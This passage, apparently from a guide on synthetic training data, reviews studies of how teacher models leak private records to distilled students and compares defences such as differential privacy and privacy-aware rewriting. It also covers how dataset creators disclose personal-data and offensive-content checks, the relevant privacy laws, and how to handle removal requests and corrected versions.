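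*From Teacher to Student* (Singh, 2025) found much more memorisation in GPT-2 models. The teacher had memorised 65% of the answers in its fine-tuning data. Students trained on the teacher's answers to the same questions memorised 13% to 32% of the original answers, depending on the student's size, compared with 33% to 52% for students trained directly on the originals. The study used a single dataset and old models, but it suggests that a teacher that has thoroughly memorised its private records can pass on many of them if the prompts match those records.

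In *Membership and Memorization in LLM Knowledge Distillation*, Zhang, Shamsabadi and colleagues (2025) split 11,000 instructions with human-written answers into two halves. They trained the teacher on one half, which they treated as private, and used only the other half to train students from the teacher. They tested six distillation methods with GPT-2, OPT and LLaMA models, then tried to tell from each student whether a given example had been in the teacher's private half.

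None of the six methods prevented this entirely, but the students leaked much less than the teachers. At a 5% false-alarm rate, one attack on the GPT-2 teacher identified 90% of its training examples. Attacks on its largest student identified 7% on average, compared with the 5% expected from guessing. Students trained on teacher-written text generally leaked the most when few false alarms were allowed. For the OPT models, the identification rate at 5% false alarms was about a third higher with this method than with the others.

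In the memorisation test, the student model reproduced as many tokens as the teacher for 11.35% of the examples, which doesn't mean that it reproduced 11% of the private records. Membership in the training data was easiest to detect in creative writing and brainstorming, while memorisation was highest in classification and questions about a supplied text. A hospital that tests its student model for only one of these risks could therefore miss the other.

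This is close to a hospital fine-tuning a teacher model on its letters and publishing the model's answers to harmless prompts. It is less like a dataset generated by a general chat model, where the private information would come from a vast pre-training collection.

### Publishing the teacher's probabilities

Some creators also publish the teacher's probabilities, or soft labels, so that student models can learn more from each row. *Dataset Distillation for Memorized Data* (Behrens and Zdeborová, 2025) shows that soft labels can contain information about examples that aren't in the dataset.

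In one experiment, a GPT-2 teacher trained on 6,000 random number sequences, each with one of 1,000 random labels. The labels followed no pattern, so the teacher could only memorise them. Students then trained on the teacher's probabilities for some of the sequences and were tested on the rest. Students that had seen 20%, 50% and 80% of the sequences correctly labelled 21%, 52% and 65% of the unseen ones, respectively, compared with about 0.1% for guessing.

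This can happen because the probabilities for one sequence depend on the same weights that store the labels of the others. With enough of these probabilities, a student can partly reconstruct the teacher. The experiment used small models and artificial data, and involved no generated text, so it doesn't show that an ordinary synthetic dataset leaks in this way. The result is still a good reason not to publish probabilities from a teacher trained on private records, even if the text is clean.

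### Removing what a student would memorise

Deleting the right rows before training can be very effective. In the study by Borkar and colleagues, the soft-distilled student had memorised 706 passages. When they removed those passages from the training data and trained a new student, it memorised only four others.

A predictor could also identify which passages a student model would memorise, using two measurements: how predictable the text was to the teacher model and how far a file-compression program could shrink it. It found every memorised passage in the test sets, with a precision of 99.4%. Precision would be lower on the full dataset, because only 0.07% of its passages were memorised, compared with a quarter of the test passages. At the same error rates, the predictor would flag about 2,700 of the million passages to find the 706 that were memorised. Deleting everything it flagged would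 still remove only about 0.3% of the dataset.

This prevents exact copying but not the spread of stereotypes. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) warns that student models may even exaggerate their teacher's stereotypes, because synthetic data tends to leave out less common perspectives. Deleting individual offensive rows won't correct that, so the creator needs to generate more varied rows or rebalance the existing ones.

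### Comparing defences on the same records

*Exploring the Empirical Privacy Landscape of Synthetic Data* (Zhao, Schwarzschild and colleagues, 2026) compared several ways of protecting private records. The researchers generated 5,000 fictional patient records and added 100 more, each containing an invented medicine such as "Mabsartinib". Some of these appeared once and others up to 64 times. The researchers then fine-tuned two models, Qwen3.5-4B and gpt-oss-20b, on differently treated versions of the data.

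One of the treatments used differential privacy. A training procedure is differentially private if adding or removing one record changes the probability of any result by at most a factor of *e*^ε, so a smaller ε gives more protection. The usual method, DP-SGD, adds noise during training.

To measure leakage, the researchers gave each model a record up to the invented medicine and ranked the correct name against 6,300 other invented names by probability. They converted the rank *r* into a score called exposure:

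exposure = log₂(6,301 / *r*)

The score is 12.6 if the correct name ranks first and averages about 1.4 if the ranking is random.

| Treatment | Average exposure, Qwen | Correct name ranked first, Qwen | Correct name ranked first, gpt-oss |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 12.22 | 86% | 73% |
| Masking with OpenAI's Privacy Filter | 12.16 | 87% | 68% |
| Goldfish (the model doesn't train on about a quarter of the tokens) | 10.38 | 53% | 37% |
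| Paraphrasing by GPT-5.5 | 6.86 | 12% | 4% |
| Privacy-aware rewriting by Qwen3.5-4B | 6.94 | 24% | 6% |
| Privacy-aware rewriting by GPT-5.5 | 2.21 | 5% | 1% |
| DP-SGD, ε = 8 | 1.74 | 0% | 0% |

Masking had almost no effect here because Privacy Filter detects names and addresses, not medicines. The test is not a fair measure of how well it hides names, but it shows that masking can leave the most revealing fact in a record untouched.

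In privacy-aware rewriting, the model was instructed to replace any rare detail that could help identify the patient with a plausible fictional one. This worked much better than paraphrasing, and stronger rewriters generally protected privacy better, though a few medicines remained in the rewritten text even with GPT-5.5.

Zhao and colleagues measured capability by how well each model predicted new records and the last medicine in a record. Direct fine-tuning did best, and DP-SGD did worse than most other treatments. Privacy-aware rewriting came close to direct fine-tuning, so it offered the best balance between privacy and capability.

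However, these measures don't test whether the rewritten records are medically correct. In one example, GPT-5.5 replaced a patient's heart bypass with a different procedure, and Qwen changed a normal pregnancy to an ectopic one. Such changes may not matter for teaching a model what records look like, but they would make the dataset unsafe for teaching it medicine.

GPT-5.5 also replaced the patient's social security number. The original began with 999, a prefix that is never issued, while the new one began with 624 and could be real.

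GPT-5.6-sol, used as an automatic judge to compare the rewritten records with the originals, was useful for assessing privacy but not quality. Its privacy scores closely matched the measured leakage, with a rank correlation of 0.89. Its quality scores had a correlation of −0.64 with capability, so the rewrites it scored higher tended to produce weaker models.

### What differential privacy does not cover

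Differential privacy limits the effect of each record, so it doesn't protect a fact that appears in many of them. Jiang and colleagues give the example of a company whose emails often mention the size of its unreleased model. Removing one email would barely change what a model learns from the rest.

Differentially private training doesn't remove offensive text, names in published prompts, or anything the model memorised before the private training began. Its formal guarantee can also be weak. With ε = 8, it allows one record to change the probability of a result by a factor of nearly 3,000. The low leakage that Zhao and colleagues measured is better evidence of protection than the guarantee.

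Differential privacy helps a dataset publisher only if the teacher model that writes the rows was trained with it. Training a student model with it does not protect people whose details are already in the published file.

Flagged words can also stay in the dataset and be masked only during training. *Surprise Masking* (Tyagi, Ghalebikesabi and colleagues, 2026) used a public model to find unusually improbable strings in code, then trained a student model without counting its prediction errors on them. In the test, an attacker had about three-quarters of each private value, such as an account ID, and 128 attempts to complete it. The attacker recovered 66% of the values after ordinary fine-tuning and 2% after the strongest masking, while the student still learned the coding tasks.

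That makes the method attractive for a company training on its own code, but anyone who opens the file can still see the values. The method was also much worse at finding ordinary personal data to remove than a detector fine-tuned for the task, with an F1 score of 0.28 compared with 0.79 on a broad PII test.

### Choosing an action

The right action depends on the content and on who will receive the dataset. Anyone can download a public dataset, and the creator can't recall the copies. People must apply for access to a gated dataset and accept its terms of use, so the creator can restrict how it is used and contact users about corrections. An internal dataset stays within one organisation, but privacy law still applies to it.

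The following rules are a starting point. They assume that the creator has a legal basis for using the data in the first place.

| Content | Public release | Gated release | Internal use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passwords, access tokens, ID and bank numbers | Replace with values that belong to nobody; warn the owner if a password or token is real | Same as public | Same as public |
| Contact details invented by the teacher | Replace with reserved numbers and addresses | Same as public | Same as public, since students may repeat them |
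| A private person identifiable from several details | Delete, and check other rows from the same source | Delete, or rewrite and have a person check the result | Rewrite; keep the original only if the task needs it, with restricted access |
| Facts about a public figure | Keep if accurate and relevant; delete false or intimate claims | Same as public | Same as public |
| Abuse in ordinary training data | Delete; rewrite only if the row contains something worth saving | Same as public | Delete, rewrite, or leave it out of training |
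| Abuse collected to train a detector | Keep with labels; replace private people's names | Same as public; preferable for the worst material | Keep with labels, apart from ordinary training data |
| A refusal that repeats a name or an insult | Replace the name; keep the insult only if the policy allows mentions | Same as public | Same as public |
| A stereotype spread across many rows | Generate more varied rows or rebalance | Same as public, or keep for research on bias | Rebalance before training |

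If a row fits several of these descriptions, the creator should apply the rule for each. For example, a hateful message about a named neighbour may belong in a dataset for training detectors, but the creator should remove the neighbour's name.

The creator should apply each change to every column, including prompts, summaries and links to source documents. A private log of what happened to each row and why also helps, because internal datasets sometimes become public later, and the creator can then use the log to find the rows that need stricter treatment first.

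## Writing the disclosure that goes out with the dataset

Someone who downloads a synthetic dataset has only the file and whatever its creator wrote about it, without access to the creator's private log or the deleted rows. A good disclosure lets them judge how much personal data and offensive content probably remains, and whether they need to check further before using the data.

### What the standard forms cover

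Researchers who submit papers to the main language-technology conferences usually go through ACL Rolling Review, the peer-review system of the Association for Computational Linguistics, and fill in its checklist. Question B4 asks whether they discussed how they checked the data they collected or used for anything that "names or uniquely identifies individual people or offensive content", and how they protected or anonymised it. In its guidance, ACL Rolling Review tells authors to explain the method, such as a script or a manual check of a sample. It adds that offensive content isn't necessarily bad, since it may be the subject of the research.

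Authors may answer "no" if they justify it, and a "no" is not a reason for rejection. But the organisers can reject a paper without review if its authors systematically leave out the justifications or the references to relevant sections.

Readers can now see the answers too, because ACL Rolling Review announced in *EMNLP 2025 to include Responsible NLP Checklists as Paper Appendices* (2025) that accepted papers would include their completed checklists, starting with EMNLP 2025. ACL 2026 used a shorter form, which dropped the questions about licences and documentation but kept B4.

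The datasheet, the questionnaire that HalluDial's creators filled in, covers more. Gebru and colleagues, who proposed it in 2018, ask whether anyone could identify people from the dataset, directly or in combination with other data, whether the contents might offend or threaten a reader, how to contact the owner, and what will happen to older versions. Hugging Face, where many creators publish datasets, offers a dataset card template with sections for risks, a contact, and personal and sensitive information, including any anonymisation.

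NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference, asks a narrower question about safeguards for releasing data or models with "a high risk for misuse". The creators of a set of invented customer emails could truthfully answer that this doesn't apply, even if some emails contain real phone numbers. *ThinkSafe* (2026), which presents a method for training reasoning models on their own safe answers, gives a fuller response. The released data consists only of refusals and harmless reasoning that passed Llama-Guard-3, and the harmful prompts stay unpublished. These safeguards reduce the risk of misuse, but they don't show whether the released text names anyone.

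None of these questions is specifically about synthetic data, so creators have to name the teacher model and state the origin of its inputs without being asked. Kapania and colleagues (2025) observed that guidance on using synthetic data responsibly had not kept pace with practice.

### Answers that rely on the data being synthetic

Yin, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Large Language Models via Fully Self-Synthetic Data*, answered "no" to B4. They reasoned that the data contained no personally identifiable information or offensive content because the model itself had generated all of it. They probably ran no check and based the claim on how the data was generated. Going by Magpie's low hate rate, they may be nearly right about hateful text, but not necessarily about names and contact details.

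A much larger example is PersonaGen-1M, a corpus of 1,031,732 invented shoppers and business buyers for studying which brands chatbots recommend. Żatuchin and Dzemesjuk (2026) state in *Demand-Side Measurement for Generative Engine Optimization* that the corpus "contains no data traceable to real individuals". They add that a model generated the names and demographics, and that the corpus has no contact details or scraped personal records.

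The researchers took about 40 million persona descriptions from four public collections, removed near-duplicates, and had xAI's Grok-4-1-fast expand each remaining description into a full profile. Then they checked that the profiles were complete, consistent and varied. They describe this pipeline in detail but report no search for personal data at any stage.

A reader can still infer from the statement that contact details are probably rare, because the profile format has no field for a phone number or email address. But each profile has a name, a free-text life story, and usually an age, a place and a job, which together could fit a real person. Some of the source descriptions may also describe real people, because Tencent's PersonaHub, one of the four collections, derived its personas from web text, which includes pages about real people.

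Outsiders can't easily settle the question. Żatuchin and Dzemesjuk openly publish a subset of 14,955 personas, but they removed the life stories and replaced the names with hashes. Because of these sensible precautions, a clean audit of the subset would provide little evidence about the two riskiest fields in the full corpus.

Researchers have used the same reasoning even when they deliberately produced harmful text. In *Synthetic Eggs in Many Baskets*, Schaffelder and Gatt (2026) answered "no" to B4 and stated that their harmful outputs contained no personally identifying information, but they described no check. One of their source datasets, Dolly-15k, includes Wikipedia passages, some of which name real people.

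Fang, Luo and colleagues (2026) disclosed in *Reverse Constitutional AI* that their data was deliberately offensive and that they started from 30,000 prompts, and they said where to find the breakdown by type of toxicity. This helps anyone deciding whether to mix the data with ordinary training text. But they also wrote that they had collected and generated no personally identifiable information, and that any names in the prompts were hypothetical or belonged to well-known people. A well-known person's name is still personal data, and it matters more when the text around it is abusive. "We kept the names of public figures and invented the rest" would have been clearer.

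The stated reason for not checking in these answers is that a model wrote the text, which would apply equally to a model with no refusal training. None of the answers cites the teacher's safety training as a reason.

### Answers that name steps

StreamSafe is a dataset for training filters that stop a chatbot partway through a harmful answer. It has about 62,000 full and partial conversations, many of them deliberately harmful. Yu, Wang and colleagues, who created the dataset, report in *SentGuard* (2026) that they screened the examples for personally identifiable information and removed or masked names, emails, phone numbers, addresses, account names and credentials. If they release the data, they plan to publish a dataset card with content warnings, and they recommend either gated access or a redacted public version. They would also forbid users to identify private individuals.

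The creators say which details they looked for and what they did with them, but they don't name a detection tool, report how many details they found or estimate how many remain. They masked identifiers only when these were "not necessary for the safety label". One of the eight harm categories is the disclosure of personal information, so identifiers may remain in the rows that illustrate it. The creators could resolve this by stating that they replaced such identifiers with invented ones.

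The description of the teacher is also vague. The researchers report using "GPT-5.5-class and Gemini-3.5-flash models" for some of the generation and evaluation, but they don't say which model wrote the unsafe answers.

Wu and Khosla are more specific about tools, naming Llama-Guard-4-12B and the spaCy library. They describe the screening of public and generated text separately, so a reader can see that the guard model's result doesn't apply to the generated text.

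Some creators publish the results for each row. Gretel (2024), a synthetic-data company, released a safety dataset of 8,361 records with safety scores alongside the prompts and responses. Users who disagree with Gretel's view of what is safe can choose a different cut-off, which they couldn't do with only a general assurance that the data is safe. The dataset's page also names several of the models that generated the data.

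### Templates and blanks

*Extending RLVR to Open-Ended Tasks via Verifiable Multiple-Choice Reformulation* (Zhang, Ding and colleagues, 2025) has a seemingly thorough statement that describes pattern searches, named-entity recognition, toxicity classifiers with "conservative thresholds" and manual spot checks. In one version of the paper, the instruction "specify tool/version if applicable" still appears where the classifier's name should be, and the licence section has an unfilled slot for a model's name.

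At least part of the statement evidently came from a template, and it contains no counts or sample sizes to show what happened to this particular data. The researchers may have done all the checks and described them badly, but a reader should treat the screening as unconfirmed until a corrected version or a dataset card supplies the details. A creator can catch leftover template text by searching the final version for brackets and the words "specify" and "insert".

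A blank answer gives readers even less information. Karamolegkou, Borah and colleagues, in *NLP for Social Good*, left B4 and nearly every other question blank in their checklist for the EACL 2026 conference. Their paper is a survey, so there may have been no dataset to check, but choosing the form's "N/A" option would have made that clear. If a paper does release a dataset, readers should treat a blank as "not checked".

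### What the law requires

Three laws are especially relevant, but only the GDPR directly binds someone who publishes a dataset without also providing a model.

| Law | Whom it binds | Personal data | Synthetic data |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR | Whoever decides why and how to use the data, if based in the EU, or if offering goods or services to people there or monitoring them | A legal basis, information for the people concerned, and a response to requests for access, correction or erasure | No separate rule; the GDPR applies if real people are identifiable |
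| EU AI Act, Article 53 | Providers of general-purpose AI models on the EU market | A public summary of training content, including whether it contains users' data | Whether the provider used synthetic data, and which models generated it |
| California's AB 2013 | Developers of generative AI systems available to the public in California | Whether the training datasets include personal information | Whether the developer used synthetic data generation |

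The GDPR normally requires a data holder to inform people when it obtains their data from someone other than them. A dataset creator can't realistically write to everyone whose name might appear in a million synthetic letters. Article 14 makes an exception when informing people would be impossible or take disproportionate effort, particularly in research. The creator must then protect people's interests in other ways, including by making the information public. A dataset card is a natural place to publish it, and should give the purpose, the legal basis, the source of the data, the kinds of personal data involved, and a contact.

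The AI Act's summary follows a template from the European Commission. The duty to publish it has applied to new models since August 2025, and providers of older models have until August 2027. The template covers measures for removing illegal content, which includes some hate speech, but most of the text that a dataset creator would call offensive is legal.

California's AB 2013, which took effect in January 2026, requires developers to post a high-level summary of their training data on their websites, including any cleaning they did. California's definition of personal information excludes much publicly available information, so an encyclopedia entry on a living politician may not count there, although it is personal data under the GDPR. A dataset card should state which definition its creator used. The AI company xAI challenged AB 2013 in federal court in December 2025, so developers should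 check the law's current status before relying on its text.

The AI Act and AB 2013 don't bind most dataset publishers, but people who train models on the data will have to report whether they used synthetic data and which model generated it. They can't do so accurately if the dataset card omits this information.

### A model disclosure

Letterbox-1M is a fictional dataset of customer letters and replies. The middle column below contains its full disclosure. The last column lists the questions left unanswered if its creator writes only "generated by an aligned model".

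| Item | Full disclosure | Questions left by the short version |
|---|---|---|
| Intended use | Training customer-service assistants. Not suitable as evidence about real customers. | Is this ordinary training data, or deliberately harmful data? |
| Teacher | Larkspur-2 Chat, version of 14 March 2026, without further fine-tuning. | Which model and version? Did fine-tuning weaken its refusals? |
| Inputs | 850,000 rows from written instructions, with both turns by the teacher. 150,000 rows that open with a real user's message from a public chat collection, version 2, which its publisher had already searched for PII. | Did real people write any of the text? |
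| Languages | 800,000 rows in English and 200,000 in Italian. | Did the checks work in every language? |
| Categories | Personal data as defined in the GDPR. Slurs, personal abuse, demeaning claims about groups, and explicit sexual text, under the attached policy. | What counted as a problem? |
| Tools and thresholds | Personal data: our patterns, version 1.3, and OpenAI's Privacy Filter, with a threshold of 0.4. Offensive text: Llama Guard 4, then a second judge using our policy. We checked prompts and responses separately. | Did anyone check the finished text? |
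| Actions on personal data | We flagged 31,400 rows. A program put reserved contact details into 24,900. People read the other 6,500, deleted 2,300, and kept 4,200 as false alarms or relevant facts about public figures. | Did the creator remove or change anything? |
| Actions on offensive text | We flagged 1,900 other rows and read them all. We deleted 240 and kept 1,660 as harmless. | Did the filter also remove harmless rows? |
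| Sample checked | After cleaning, two people independently read 6,000 random rows, with no more than one from each seed. They found personal data in four and offensive text in none. In a separate test, they found 90 of 100 known bad rows. | Has anyone read the data? |
| Estimated remainder | Personal data: about 740 rows, with a 95% upper bound of 1,700. Offensive text: an upper bound of 560 rows. These figures allow for the reviewers' misses. | How many bad rows should a user expect? |
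| Known gaps | Personal data is most common in the 30,000 Italian rows that open with real users' messages (5 of 1,000 in an extra sample). We did not look for people identifiable only by combining rows. We checked for stereotypes only in English. | Where should a user look first? |
| Corrections | Write to removals@example.org. We answer within one month. This is version 1.1, and its checksum is in the accompanying file. | Whom can an affected person contact? |

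The estimates come from the sample. Four bad rows in 6,000 is 0.067%, and dividing by the reviewers' recall of 0.9 gives 0.074%, or about 740 rows in a million. The four rows still count, although the reviewers corrected them. The upper bounds are calculated as for any random sample, then also divided by 0.9. Allowing for uncertainty about the recall would make them somewhat higher.

A short disclosure that only calls the teacher model "aligned" is of some use. If the word means refusal-trained, readers can expect fewer openly hateful answers than from a model without such training. But creators also use it for models trained to follow instructions or to write in a preferred style. Even when it does mean refusal-trained, it describes only the teacher, so users still need to know what the dataset's rows contain.

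Small changes in wording can make a claim much stronger than the evidence. "The dataset contains no personal data" would be false for Letterbox-1M, and hard to establish for almost any large dataset of letters. "We found no offensive text in 6,000 random rows" is true and lets readers work out an upper bound on the rate of offensive text themselves. "We filtered the data with Llama Guard 4" leaves open whether the creator deleted the flagged rows, read them, or only counted them.

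A student with a small budget can't do everything in the table. They can still write something more useful than "generated by an aligned model":

> Larkspur-2 Chat wrote the responses. The prompts are real users' messages from a public collection. I have not checked either for personal data or offensive text. Please check both before publishing anything based on this dataset.

A statement that a check is missing takes a few minutes to write, and readers are unlikely to mistake it for evidence of safety. ACL Rolling Review tells its reviewers not to penalise authors for honesty about limitations, so a researcher shouldn't lose much by including one.

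### Removal requests

Suppose a man finds his phone number in one of Letterbox's complaint letters and asks the creator to remove it. The creator should search every column for the number, with and without spaces or a country code, then check other rows from the same seed.

One detail can appear in many rows. StreamSafe's training set, for example, has 7,000 full conversations and 49,000 partial ones made by cutting the full ones short, an average of seven partial copies per conversation. A phone number near the start of an answer could appear in eight rows, and deleting only the row where someone found it would leave seven.

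Replacing a phone number in a synthetic letter takes almost no effort, so the creator should act on the request even if the match may be a phantom disclosure. For the same reason, the creator has little need for proof that the number belongs to the requester, and a copy of the requester's passport would be more personal data to protect. Requests to delete true and relevant facts about public figures need more thought, because removing those facts could make the dataset worse.

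The GDPR generally allows one month to respond to a request, with up to two more if requests are complex or numerous. The right to erasure has exceptions, including some for research, but a creator who relies on one must still reply and give reasons.

The creator also needs to prevent the number from returning in the next version, especially if they plan to generate more rows from the same seeds. They can keep a list of removed details and search each new version for them. The list is itself personal data, so it should stay private.

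Hashing the list gives less protection than it seems to, because an ordinary computer can hash all ten billion possible ten-digit numbers within hours and compare the results with the list. Adding a key to each number before hashing prevents this as long as the key stays secret. Hashed names have the same weakness, because anyone can hash a list of common names and look for matches.

### Corrected versions and old copies

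Each correction should produce a new version number and a short note on what changed. It is also useful to publish a checksum, a short code computed from the whole file that changes if anyone alters the file. Żatuchin and Dzemesjuk publish one for PersonaGen-1M so that anyone with the corpus can confirm it is the file they analysed. Someone with an old copy of Letterbox could likewise compare checksums and discover that the creator has withdrawn that version.

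Hugging Face and similar sites keep a history of each dataset, so users can still download earlier versions after the creator uploads a new file. A creator who removes a private person's details also has to delete the affected files from that history and ask any known mirrors to do the same.

It is harder to correct copies that people have already downloaded. *Beyond the Safety Bundle* (2024) examines Anthropic's Helpful and Harmless dataset, a collection of human preferences between chatbot answers, which developers had already used to train more than 200 models. Correcting a row in the dataset today would not change any of those models. Their developers would have to learn of the correction, decide that it mattered, and retrain their models or block the relevant output.

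The GDPR covers part of this problem. If a data holder has made personal data public and must erase it, they must take reasonable steps to tell others using the data about the erasure request, taking account of cost and available technology. They must also notify the recipients to whom they disclosed the data, unless that is impossible or would take disproportionate effort. The creator of a gated dataset can email everyone who has a copy, but the creator of an open one may only be able to post a prominent notice on the dataset's page.

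Gating has to start at release, because a gate added later doesn't record earlier users. Reading every application takes work, but a gate that approves everyone automatically still collects addresses for sending corrections. The creator should ask only for the information needed to send them, because the list of users is also personal data.

Gating a dataset also makes outside scrutiny harder. Żatuchin and Dzemesjuk share their full corpus only on request, for non-commercial research, and record who asked and why. They acknowledge that readers can't verify the published statistics without contacting them. A creator who gates a dataset can reduce this problem by publishing a random sample that people have read in full and cleaned. The sample should keep the same fields as the gated data wherever possible, since auditors can't check fields that are missing.

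### Could disclosure help someone misuse the data?

Letterbox's card identifies the 30,000 rows where personal data is most common, so someone looking for real phone numbers knows where to start. A creator might reasonably conclude that a vaguer card would be safer.

But the card saves a determined misuser little time, because free detectors can search a million rows in hours and the languages and sources are usually obvious from the text. It helps ordinary users much more. Most would never have run a detector, and with the card they can leave out those 30,000 rows or check them first.

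The argument for secrecy is stronger for individual rows. If the creator knows that row 48,112 contains someone's home address, they should fix the row rather than publish its number. If a row contains a working password, they should warn the owner and remove the password before mentioning the problem publicly. The card can then report how many passwords the creator found without giving their locations.

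For offensive text that belongs in the dataset, row-level labels usually do more good than harm. They make it easier for developers to keep harmful rows out of ordinary training data. Someone could also sort Gretel's records by safety score to find the worst ones, but they could get similar scores without the labels by running a classifier on the 8,361 records.

Corrections can also expose people. If versions 1.1 and 1.2 differ by a single record, anyone with both files can compare them and find the person who asked for removal. Creators can make this harder by grouping routine removals into scheduled releases with many other changes, and by publishing only the number of rows changed. An urgent removal, such as the address of someone who is being stalked, shouldn't wait for a scheduled release. It is better to withdraw the whole file until the next version is ready, so that there is no new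 file to compare with the old one.
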